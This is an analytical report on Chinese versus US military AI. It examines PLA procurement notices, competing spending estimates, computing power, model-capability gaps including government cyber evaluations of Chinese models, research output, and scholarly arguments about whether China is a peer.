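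The earliest notice dates from October 2024, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In it, a military buyer wanted to run the GLM models of Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, on an office network. In January 2026 another buyer wanted servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May a third asked for comments on a plan to use four families of models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, to write software and build AI agents on a network with no internet connection.

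Two notices followed in July. One was for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and make clinical decisions. The other specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and included the terms "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

In December 2025 the Department of War had written only that civilian breakthroughs gave the PLA an "opportunity". These notices show military buyers trying to take that opportunity on networks cut off from the outside. They do not show that anyone has finished the harder work of connecting the models to military data and training officers to use them. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Some of the uses are also quite ordinary, such as an office network and a hospital.

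The committees also reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The chairmen wrote in their foreword that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified Zhipu's latest model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. That would explain the Cyberspace Force's interest but not the visits, since it could download the model. Perhaps it wanted help adapting the model, or early access to the next one. The report's classified annex may contain more.

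### From obstacles to "delivering"

Bresnick had spent 2024 drawing attention to the PLA's difficulties. The June study examined Chinese complaints, and CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024) followed in Foreign Affairs in December. Bresnick's CEPA article listed China's dependence on foreign chips, doubts about whether the PLA had enough skilled people, and centralized decision-making that might keep it from using decision support well.

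The March 2026 article with Probasco and McFaul has a very different emphasis. The three researchers acknowledge that Chinese state media may exaggerate what the new systems can do, but write that "our analysis shows that the PLA is delivering". They describe an ecosystem that connects new research with front-line operations and expect China to keep the gap between the two militaries narrow.

The article draws on thousands of requests from 2023 to 2025, while the complaints that Bresnick studied were from 2020 to 2022. The requests show that the PLA was trying out AI on a wide range of tasks and giving suppliers little time. In 2021, Fedasiuk had noted as a weakness that none of the contracts focused on resilient networks. By 2026, the three researchers could write that the PLA was developing AI to make its communications more resilient and to detect intruders in its networks. This newer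 evidence should have changed the mind of anyone who took the earlier complaints to mean that the PLA was stuck.

But the evidence does not support the word "delivering". The researchers' first two examples are that the PLA "is developing" drone swarms that can identify, track and attack an enemy, and that it is asking manufacturers to build robots. These examples show effort, but not that any PLA unit has received a working product.

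The new records also do not show that the PLA has overcome its old obstacles. According to the article, it still lacks combat experience and many of the datasets it needs, such as the electronic signatures of foreign radars, while the United States still has "critical advantages" in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. Even if the gap is narrow, these advantages mean that the PLA is behind.

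In 2024 Bresnick thought centralized decision-making might limit the usefulness of decision-support software. In 2026 the three researchers wrote that China's leaders want such software because they do not trust the PLA's chain of command. Both could be true, because leaders who distrust their officers might buy the software and then refuse to let the officers act on its advice.

The change of emphasis probably owes much to the type of source. In 2021, CSET described the PLA as having made "extraordinary progress in procuring AI systems", based on a different team's study of purchase records. Bresnick found barriers in 2024 after reading articles about them, and the researchers in 2026 found ambition and speed after reading requests for new technology. Someone who read only the Pentagon's tenders would probably be more impressed with the Pentagon than someone who read only its auditors' reports.

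The three researchers also argue that rapid prototyping will speed up the PLA's learning even if some of the systems fail. This is plausible, but it depends on someone using the results of one project in the next. About three-quarters of the suppliers that won public contracts in 2023 and 2024 won only one. Many of their prototypes may never have been developed further, or the PLA may have ordered the successful ones in secret. McFaul and colleagues note that a supplier that does well on a public contract can get access to contracts the PLA never advertises.

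The notices do not include delivery records, which would help show whether a purchase led to a working product. None of the contract fields in CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* covers delivery, testing or use. The 2020 collection includes 2,845 notices that changed or cancelled something, so not every purchase went as planned. Better signs of a working product would be a repeat order for hundreds of copies, a maintenance contract for software already in service, or a course to train its operators.

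## How much each side spends on military AI

Researchers who have tried to compare the two sides' spending on military AI have got very different results, although many of the purchase notices that CSET collected include a price. Estimates of the PLA's annual AI spending range from about $300 million to $2.7 billion. The Pentagon publishes detailed budget documents, but analysts' estimates of its AI spending in 2020 still range from $800 million to $4 billion.

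### The $70 billion claim

In 2018 and 2019, many people in Washington believed that China was spending many times more on AI than the United States. According to the CSET study *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019), the most prominent source of this belief was a July 2018 speech by VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general. She said that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020.

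Jamieson did not specify whether this was government money, and the Air Force never published its method. Commentators often treated the figure as public research spending anyway. An opinion article in The Hill set the $70 billion beside the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, a ratio of more than 17 to 1. But the $70 billion may have covered all AI spending in China, public and private, while the $4 billion was one department's research budget. MIT Technology Review called the origin of the $70 billion "something of a mystery" and suggested that the figure had helped spread the fear that the United States was losing an arms race.

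### Acharya and Arnold's estimate

Acharya and Arnold used the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018. They began with civilian research, because two large funding programmes publish descriptions of their projects. AI accounted for about 1 to 3 percent of funding in the basic research programme and about 3 to 10 percent in the applied research and development programme. They applied these shares to all civilian research spending and estimated that $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion went to AI.

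The PLA publishes no such project descriptions, so the military estimate needed more guesswork:

1. The ministry reported $120.7 billion of spending on science and technology but did not explain $44.8 billion of it. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of the unexplained money was military, which they considered highly unlikely, to get an upper limit.
2. They counted about 60 percent of it as research and development, a proportion from an earlier study of 2011 data. That left about $27 billion.
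3. They assumed that AI took between 1 and 10 percent, roughly as in civilian research. The result was $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion.

They attached "very low certainty" to this range and asked readers to take only orders of magnitude from their figures. Spending could be below $0.3 billion, because only the last step of the estimate allows for a low value. If half of the unexplained money was military, the range would fall to about $0.13 billion to $1.35 billion.

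The AI share is also open to dispute. Researchers at STPI, an institute that advises the White House on science policy, examined the same two civilian programmes and found that only 1.0 and 0.7 percent of the money went to AI-focused projects. Applying 0.7 percent to the $27 billion would put the PLA's figure at about $190 million. The researchers concluded that nobody could credibly estimate China's broader government spending on civilian AI research, and the military estimate uses the AI share from the civilian one.

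Acharya and Arnold had better support for ruling out very large numbers. Their total for civilian and military research together was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, and a total in the tens of billions would have required much more extreme assumptions. They judged that the Chinese and US governments were spending on the same order of magnitude, though they had not studied American spending in any depth.

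One set of estimates suggested that the Pentagon might be spending more on AI than the PLA, with $4 billion against at most $2.7 billion. MIT Technology Review made this point, but later reworded its article to be more cautious about the Chinese military figure. The estimates also compared planned American spending for 2020 with Chinese spending in 2018. The Pentagon's figure for fiscal 2019 was about $1.4 billion, which is within the range estimated for China's military.

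### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of PLA contracts by Fedasiuk and colleagues, estimates that the PLA spends roughly $1.6 billion a year on AI and autonomy. China's official 2021 defence budget was $209 billion, and the PLA spends about 41 percent of its budget on equipment, or roughly $86 billion. Of the public contracts in the study, 1.9 percent were related to AI or autonomy, and the estimate applies that share to the equipment budget.

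The 41 percent is from 2017, the last year for which Beijing published details, and the contracts are from 2020. The gap matters little if the proportions are stable. It matters more that the 1.9 percent is a share of the number of contracts, but the researchers applied it to spending.

AI can make up a larger share of a military's contracts than of its spending. If a military signs 100 contracts, with two for AI software at $240,000 each, 97 for spare parts at the same price and one for a $100 million ship, AI makes up 2 percent of the contracts but only about 0.4 percent of the spending. The AI contracts in the 2020 collection averaged about $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million. Only 205 of the 343 listed a price, and those prices add up to $49 million. The $1.6 billion figure is more than 30 times that total. (A note in the study gives the sum of the listed prices as 3.5 billion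 yuan, which must be an error for about 350 million.)

Fedasiuk and colleagues call their estimate a minimum because it leaves out much research and development and because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. Both are good reasons to think the estimate is too low. But if ships, aircraft and missiles take up most of the equipment budget, the 1.9 percent is too high, and the PLA could have been spending less than the estimated minimum.

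Fedasiuk and colleagues took their upper figure of $2.7 billion from Acharya and Arnold. The resulting range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion combines a minimum for equipment with a maximum for research, from different years, so it does not give the lower and upper limits of one quantity. They also concluded more loosely that the PLA's annual AI spending was "in the low billions of U.S. dollars", which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

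### Whether to count the drones

Fedasiuk and colleagues compared their range with estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems. They judged that the two militaries were spending about the same amount. The South China Morning Post reported that the PLA could be spending as much as the United States "or even more".

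Counting AI and autonomy on both sides puts the Pentagon's spending ahead of the PLA's, though the ranges overlap slightly. The PLA leads only if one ignores the second American figure, which would be unfair because the search of Chinese contracts included words such as "unmanned" and "autonomous", as the researchers acknowledge in a note.

The comparison can also exclude vehicles on both sides. Removing the 121 vehicle contracts from the Chinese total leaves 222, or 1.2 percent of public awards. The same calculation then gives about $1.0 billion, which is in the middle of the Pentagon's range for AI alone.

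| What the comparison counts | PLA | US military | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA: AI and autonomy; US: AI only | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | PLA |
| AI and autonomy on both sides | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | US, with some overlap |
| AI without vehicles on both sides | About $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | Neither |

The $4 billion in the earlier debate falls within the Pentagon's combined range, so it may simply have reflected a broader definition of AI.

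### The $535.5 million in later notices

Of the award notices that McFaul and colleagues collected, 2,090 gave a contract value. These values totaled $535.5 million over 2023 and 2024, or about $268 million a year. That is about one-sixth of the earlier $1.6 billion figure, but the difference does not by itself show that the PLA cut its AI spending.

The $535.5 million figure is a sum of published prices. It excludes secret contracts, the 767 notices without a price, and the contracts missing from early 2023. The $1.6 billion figure is instead an estimate for the whole equipment budget, most of which nobody outside China can see.

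Priced awards from May to December 2024 came to $183.2 million, nearly four times the comparable 2020 figure of $49 million, which covered the same number of months. However, the later study also searched more widely. The average priced contract had hardly changed, at about $256,000.

### The Pentagon's requests for 2026 and 2027

American spending appears to have grown a great deal since 2020. In its request for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own budget category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. The total therefore includes remotely piloted aircraft, even those with very little AI.

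Pentagon funding for autonomy is also hard to track. In *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, Sherman (2025) reported on an analysis that identified this funding by searching budget documents for terms such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The method is much the same as CSET's search of Chinese contract titles and has the same weaknesses.

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack. It requested another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had absorbed the Replicator drone programme in late 2025. The request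 would raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion.

Much of this 240-fold increase comes from a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request gathers "all unmanned efforts" under the group's oversight, including operations, training and maintenance. The services were already paying for many of these under other headings. The $13.4 billion for 2026 is a better comparison, but the 2027 category appears to be wider.

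The money is also uncertain. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion total through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) noted that most of the group's funding depended on reconciliation. Congress was still debating the package in early December 2026, two months after the fiscal year began.

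Separate figures for AI are harder to find. *FY 2027 Department of War Budget*, an unofficial analysis of the budget documents, puts the AI request at $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for infrastructure. MeriTalk reported that the administration also wanted money for new AI technology and for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. If the unofficial figures are right, about $12.5 billion of the request is for uses other than infrastructure. Some of the AI money may appear in the autonomy figures, so adding the two could count it twice.

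Beijing publishes no comparable figures, but a rough comparison is possible. China's official defence budget for 2024 was $232 billion. If 41 percent still went on equipment, the PLA would have needed to spend about 14 percent of its equipment money on AI and autonomy to match the $13.4 billion American request for 2026. That is more than seven times the 1.9 percent share in the 2020 contracts. A 14 percent share would be less implausible if it included every remotely piloted aircraft, as the Pentagon's figure does.

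### What a yuan buys

All the Chinese figures so far use market exchange rates, which understate what the PLA gets for its money. Chinese soldiers earn less than American ones, and many Chinese goods cost less. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries.

If a drone costs the PLA 720,000 yuan, that is $100,000 at a market rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. If a comparable American drone costs $200,000, the parity rate for drones is 3.6 yuan to the dollar. At the parity rate, a thousand Chinese drones count as $200 million of spending instead of $100 million.

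Different goods have different parity rates, and the choice of rate can change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) put China's 2024 military spending at $471 billion, about double the official budget but only 36 percent of comparable American spending. They argue that claims of $700 billion rest on flawed conversions and inconsistent accounting for items outside the official budget.

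Estimates of China's spending on military pay depend heavily on how yuan are converted to dollars. Fravel and colleagues convert the PLA's payroll of 494.3 billion yuan at 3.38 to the dollar, which raises it from about $69 billion to $146 billion. According to National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending*, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, began with a nearly identical payroll of $68 billion for 2022 and raised it to $293 billion, $147 billion more than Fravel and colleagues' figure. The Pentagon estimates China's actual military spending at $330 billion to $450 billion, a range that allows for both market rates and purchasing power (Bertuca, 2024, *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*). China's announced budget for 2023 was $220 billion.

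Nobody has a good purchasing-power parity rate for military AI. If China had spent the whole $1.6 billion from 2021 on wages, and the rate for soldiers' pay also suited engineers, the spending would be equivalent to about $3.4 billion in the United States. If China had spent it all on imported chips, it would be equivalent to no more than $1.6 billion, and less if the PLA paid smugglers a premium. Fedasiuk and colleagues write in a note that the yuan had "more than four times" the dollar's purchasing power in 2020. They seem to have misread a rate of about four yuan to the dollar, which would make Chinese spending worth roughly 1.7 times its value at the market exchange rate.

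### The equipment comparison of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* described a study by the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington. The group estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The PLA had first outspent the Pentagon in 2022, by about $3 billion.

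The finding is compatible with a large American lead in total spending. The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* cites totals for 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which put the United States at $954 billion and China at $336 billion. The Pentagon spends much more of its money on operations and on maintaining what it already has. (President Trump wrote that China was spending over $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. That is about 12 times the Stockholm figure, and something like a fifth of China's entire economy.)

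*La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (Noude, 2026) reported that other researchers dispute the use of purchasing power parity to adjust for prices and consider such figures for Chinese spending inflated. According to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026), Deal responds that the group did not convert Chinese spending into dollars, but estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable systems.

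Valuing Chinese equipment at the prices of comparable American systems avoids the exchange rate, but analysts have to decide which systems are comparable. If American shipyards raise their prices, the estimate of Chinese spending also goes up, even if the PLA has bought nothing more. China's lead in 2024 would disappear if the prices assigned to its equipment were 4 percent too high.

The study is even less informative about AI. Deal points to satellite images of a growing aircraft factory in Chengdu, which probably builds the J-20 stealth fighter, but the images don't show anything about the aircraft's software. A comparison of procurement also leaves out much of what the Pentagon spends on autonomy. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters in April that funding the Autonomous Warfare Group from research and development money made sense because the group would be trying out new systems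 every few weeks. For figures on AI, the news coverage cited older research, including CSET's five-year-old estimate of "more than $1.6 billion each year".

### Secret budgets and civilian research

Both militaries keep some AI spending secret. American intelligence agencies publish their total budgets but not how much goes to AI. Classified purchases could raise or lower the estimates of Chinese spending. Suppose half of China's $86 billion equipment budget was secret. If AI made up 5 percent of the secret half, because the PLA hides its best programs, estimated AI spending would rise from $1.6 billion to about $3 billion. If the secret half was mostly missiles and submarines and AI made up only 0.5 percent, the estimate would fall to about $1 billion.

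Another problem is that much civilian research has military uses. The Next Web's *Why China’s ‘military AI budget’ is irrelevant* (2019) overstates this when it argues that "all AI is military AI", since software that recommends videos, for example, has little military use. But including civilian spending could completely change the comparison, and it is easy to include it for only one country.

Acharya and Arnold identified 48 Chinese "guidance funds" that might invest in AI, with fundraising targets totalling $628 billion. Governments put up some of the money for these funds and seek the rest from investors. The researchers estimated that the funds had raised no more than a third of the total target and would invest at most a fifth of what they had raised in any one year, mostly in technologies other than AI. This gave an estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion for AI businesses in 2018, though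 they suspected the true figure was lower. According to a Stanford estimate cited in coverage of Deal's study, government funds invested $184 billion in Chinese AI companies from 2000 to 2023, an average of just under $8 billion a year.

A fair comparison would have to include American private investment, and Acharya and Arnold expected it would then favour the United States. Military budgets also exclude most of the cost of the models that both sides now use. Google paid to develop Gemini, which the Pentagon offers its staff, and Alibaba paid to develop Qwen, which a PLA unit can download for free.

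## Chips, models, papers and talent as measures of military standing

Both militaries now use AI that companies developed at their own expense, so analysts often judge the PLA by China's strength in AI as a whole. National figures are easy to find and come out several times a year, while the PLA publishes almost nothing about how well its software works. In 2026 the United States led in computing power and had the best models, but China led in research papers and patents.

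### Computing power

The United States has about 1.7 times as much data centre capacity as China, 53.7 gigawatts to 31.9, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). Its lead is far larger in the number of data centres. The Next Web (2026), drawing on Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. Chinese data centres may be much larger on average, or the two sources may define a data centre differently.

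Neither figure shows how many advanced AI chips the buildings contain, and chips are China's main weakness. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, cites an estimate that American computing capacity is more than ten times China's if the United States exports no advanced chips. (*Red Lines* is a June study of the security risks of Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security, which also published Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*.)

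JPMorganChase's researchers think China can design competitive AI chips but can't make enough of them. Export controls keep China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the bank's analysts expect no serious Chinese rival to ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, for at least ten years. China has plenty of buildings and electricity, but the bank repeats an estimate that as many as 80 percent of Chinese data centres may be idle, which it blames on a shortage of advanced servers.

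The United States clearly leads in computing power, but a national shortage in China does not necessarily leave the PLA short. If China had a tenth of America's computing power and gave 5 percent of it to its military, while the United States gave its own military 0.5 percent, the two militaries would have the same amount. Nobody has published the real shares, though the PLA's efforts to get Nvidia chips suggest that the shortage does affect it.

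### The gap between the best models

Researchers often measure the gap between models in months, by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of 144.6. The version of OpenAI's o3 released in April 2025 scored 146.8. This puts DeepSeek at least seven months behind, though the estimate is rough because the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI's average gap since 2023 is also seven months, with a range of four to 14, and no Chinese model reached the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025.

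US government tests in 2026 gave similar results. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

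The gap between the best American and Chinese models can look trivial when expressed as a percentage. According to AI News, the AI Index found that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026, and that the two countries' models had traded first place several times since early 2025. Epoch AI's scores show no such changes in the lead, presumably because they come from different tests. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October and called it the smallest on record.

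Two models can differ greatly in ability but get similar scores if the test is easy. CAISI uses a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91 percent. But if the weaker model already solves 95 percent, the same 400 points raise the success rate only to about 99.5 percent.

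Harder tests seem to separate the two countries' models more. In early December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that American companies held all ten top places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 12th with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks for AI agents. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. On this ranking, the gap that the Pentagon saw narrowing in 2024 is now widening.

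The size of the gap also depends on the task. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which within a day took first place from an Anthropic model on a leaderboard for building web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported British and American government tests of the model's hacking ability. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Hacking is much closer than building web pages to what a military would want.

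### Papers, patents and people

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, publishes the best-known comparison of research. It looks at the most-cited 10 percent of papers in each technology, as Coughter explains. On this measure the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies from 2003 to 2007, and China led in 57 from 2019 to 2023. The list has since grown to 74 technologies, and China leads in 66, according to Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner*. In March 2026 The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* reported that China was moving towards a monopolistic position in most major fields, many with military uses.

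ASPI uses "monopoly" to mean a concentration of research, and rates the risk of one as high if a country has at least eight of the ten leading institutions and about three times its nearest rival's share of the top papers. Generative AI is among the fields rated high, yet American companies make the best generative models. The leading American developers publish little about how they build them, so counting papers leaves out much of their work. Anyone can read the papers that are published, including engineers at American arms companies.

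The tracker is more useful as an early sign of where Chinese engineering may be strong in ten years. ASPI maintains a separate tracker of Chinese universities' links to defence, and The Strategist recommends using the two together. That would show which strong laboratories have military connections, but not what the PLA has received from them.

The AI Index also puts China ahead in research. Chinese researchers produced 23.2 percent of the world's AI publications and received 20.6 percent of citations, compared with 12.6 percent of citations for the United States. If both Chinese figures cover the same papers, the average Chinese paper received slightly fewer citations than the world average. But the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

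Chinese organizations account for 69.7 percent of AI patents worldwide. The Next Web says these are patents filed, while AI News says they are patents granted, which would be more impressive because an examiner has to approve them. AI News adds that American patents have more impact. Patents can at least show what military researchers are attempting. Beihang University, which works closely with the PLA, has applied to patent ways of using DeepSeek to improve decisions by drone swarms, though it could apply without having flown a swarm.

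The figures on talent are the hardest to interpret. According to daily.dev, the AI Index found that the movement of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. That is bad for a country that has long relied on foreign researchers, but the figure covers only arrivals. It does not show how many skilled people either country has, and those who stayed away did not necessarily go to China. CSET's researchers still counted talent as an American advantage in March 2026.

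The table also gives the number of notable models each country released in 2025, taken from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Indicator | Latest figure | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre capacity | US 53.7 GW, China 31.9 GW | US |
| Best model, Artificial Analysis score | US 65, China 47 | US |
| Notable models released in 2025 | US 50, China 30 | US |
| Technologies led in highly cited research | China 66, US 8 | China |
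| Share of AI citations | China 20.6%, US 12.6% | China |
| Share of AI patents | China 69.7% | China |
| AI talent moving to the US | Down 89% since 2017 | US in stock, but with a worsening trend |

### Allison and Schmidt's case that China is a peer

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt made the best-known case for Chinese parity in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security uses of AI, and thought it could overtake the United States within a decade. They cited strong state support, Chinese companies' success with products such as face recognition and mobile payments, and the country's huge population, which supplies data and engineers.

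Most of this evidence concerned inputs and civilian products. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which called China a peer "in many areas" the following year, so the two judgments are not independent.

Allison and Schmidt's forecast runs to about 2030. It has been accurate about research papers but, so far, inaccurate about models. They were right to reject the idea that China could only imitate. Its developers have stayed within a year of the frontier with far fewer advanced chips, which makes China a serious competitor. Remler, who does not admire Chinese AI policy, estimates that Chinese developers lagged by three to 12 months over the past two years.

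The word "peer" is imprecise, however. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) calls China "a peer competitor in AI" and in the next sentence urges the United States to "preserve its leadership". Both can be true if a peer is any rival close enough to worry about. But if "peer" is read as "equal", the model tests contradict the claim.

### Ding's case that diffusion matters more

Jeffrey Ding told the Review Commission in 2019 that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. He thinks analysts pay too much attention to inventions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, make a country more powerful mainly by spreading through its whole economy, which can take decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical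 engineers, spread new machinery through its factories, and became the leading economic power.

China looks weaker by this argument than by its patent figures. In an earlier article on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding sorted measures from the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those about creating technology and those about spreading it. China's average world rank was about 14th for creating technology and about 47th for spreading it. Chinese companies were also much slower than American ones to adopt cloud computing.

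JPMorganChase's researchers cite Ding and agree that adoption is important, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion, describing rapid adoption as China's main strategy and a likely advantage. They disagree with Ding largely about whether China is now good at spreading AI.

Some evidence suggests that China has become better at adopting new technology since 2020. According to Remler, more than 20 large state-owned industrial companies began integrating DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025, though a state company that announces an AI project so quickly may be following political fashion. China also installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest reporting period, nearly nine times as many as the United States, but it has roughly eight times as many factory workers, so the rate per worker is about the same. Ding's rankings are old and cover far more than AI, but this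 newer evidence is too weak to overturn them.

Neither account measures diffusion within the PLA. Chinese factories could adopt AI quickly while brigades, which have no customers or competitors, adopt it slowly.

### From national strength to military strength

To infer military standing from national AI strength, an analyst has to accept three premises:

1. The military can get the AI that its country produces.
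2. The military can absorb it, by connecting it to its own data, weapons and staff work.
3. The AI it has absorbed changes what happens in combat.

The first premise probably holds for Chinese software. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the Party, though "practical friction" slows adoption. The 2017 law that Remler cites requires organizations to support intelligence work. It stops short of requiring them to build weapons, but few Chinese executives would want to refuse on that basis. American companies have more freedom to refuse. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after its employees protested, although it now supplies Gemini to the Pentagon.

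Military-civil fusion matters less for language models than this contrast suggests, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The PLA can download these models, as its requests for DeepSeek and Qwen suggest, but so can any other army. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones. An army from a country with no AI industry could therefore have been about four months behind the frontier, if it had the computers to run the best open model.

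A Chinese lead in open-weight models gives the PLA little that its opponents cannot also have. The American lead in closed models is easier to keep because the developers can refuse to serve Chinese customers, though Chinese military researchers have reportedly used American models to train their own systems.

Chips and people differ from models and papers because a military cannot download them. If the PLA takes a thousand advanced processors or a hundred good engineers from a Chinese company, the company has to do without them.

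### What an army can absorb

The evidence for the second premise is much weaker. Remler thinks current Chinese models are good enough for planning and intelligence analysis, where a slow answer is acceptable, but too immature for wider military use. Besides problems with data and trust, a weapon may lack the power or computing hardware to run the models, and jamming can cut its link to a larger computer.

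Compression partly solves the hardware problem. Developers can store each of a model's numbers, or parameters, in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 235 billion parameters then needs about 118 gigabytes instead of 470, which is still far too much for a small drone. Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model has about half a billion parameters and would need only a quarter of a gigabyte. Remler expects compressed models to bring near-frontier performance to the battlefield eventually. For now, the models that fit on a drone are well below the frontier in both countries, so the gap between the best Chinese and American models matters little for them.

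Slow absorption also makes a lead of a few months less valuable. Suppose the PLA takes one year to put a new model into its command posts and the US military takes two. If Chinese models are seven months behind, the PLA will be using software equivalent to American models from 19 months earlier, while the US military will be using models from 24 months earlier. The PLA's deployed software would then be five months ahead. The figures of one and two years are invented, but they show how much depends on the speed of absorption, which none of the national indicators measure.

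For most uses, the third premise is still largely a forecast. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe used the history of electricity to argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces broadly but slowly, and most of all in countries with a strong industrial base. Remler gives a recent example that points to faster effects. Anthropic's models reportedly assisted the targeting for American strikes on more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. US forces also struck many targets in the opening days of earlier wars without language models, so judging what the models added would require knowing how many targets the same staff could have prepared without them.

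Cyber operations require the fewest steps to turn a good model into a military effect, because the target is already a computer and the attacker doesn't have to fit the model into a missile or wait for new doctrine. National model scores are therefore most informative about military ability in this field, and they favour the United States. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model for such work, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier.

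### Remler's case for ignoring the ranking

Remler thinks analysts spend too much time on how far China is behind. A Chinese system that can carry out a cyberattack without human help is dangerous to Americans even if an American system could do it better. Remler also thinks rankings make US officials complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. To illustrate this, *Red Lines* plots scores from a hacking test in two charts, one showing a widening gap between the countries and the other showing Chinese models climbing towards thresholds for more dangerous attacks.

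In June Remler predicted that Chinese models could start to speed up attackers' work substantially in 2026. The July tests of Kimi K3 suggest this was about right. The testers gave the model a 32-step attack to carry out on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it got to step 17, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Their simulation had no active defenders, so a well-run network would be harder to attack.

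This is a good argument for testing what Chinese models can do, and a ranking alone would not have shown the one successful attempt. But Remler goes too far in writing that a fully automated Chinese attack poses a greater risk "regardless of how much U.S. systems improve", because defenders can use AI too. JPMorganChase's researchers point out that models that find flaws in software also help its owners secure it. If American models are six months ahead, American companies have some time to find and fix flaws before Chinese models can exploit them. Relative ability also matters in other kinds of fighting, such as when one side uses software to find ships and the other uses it to plan decoys.

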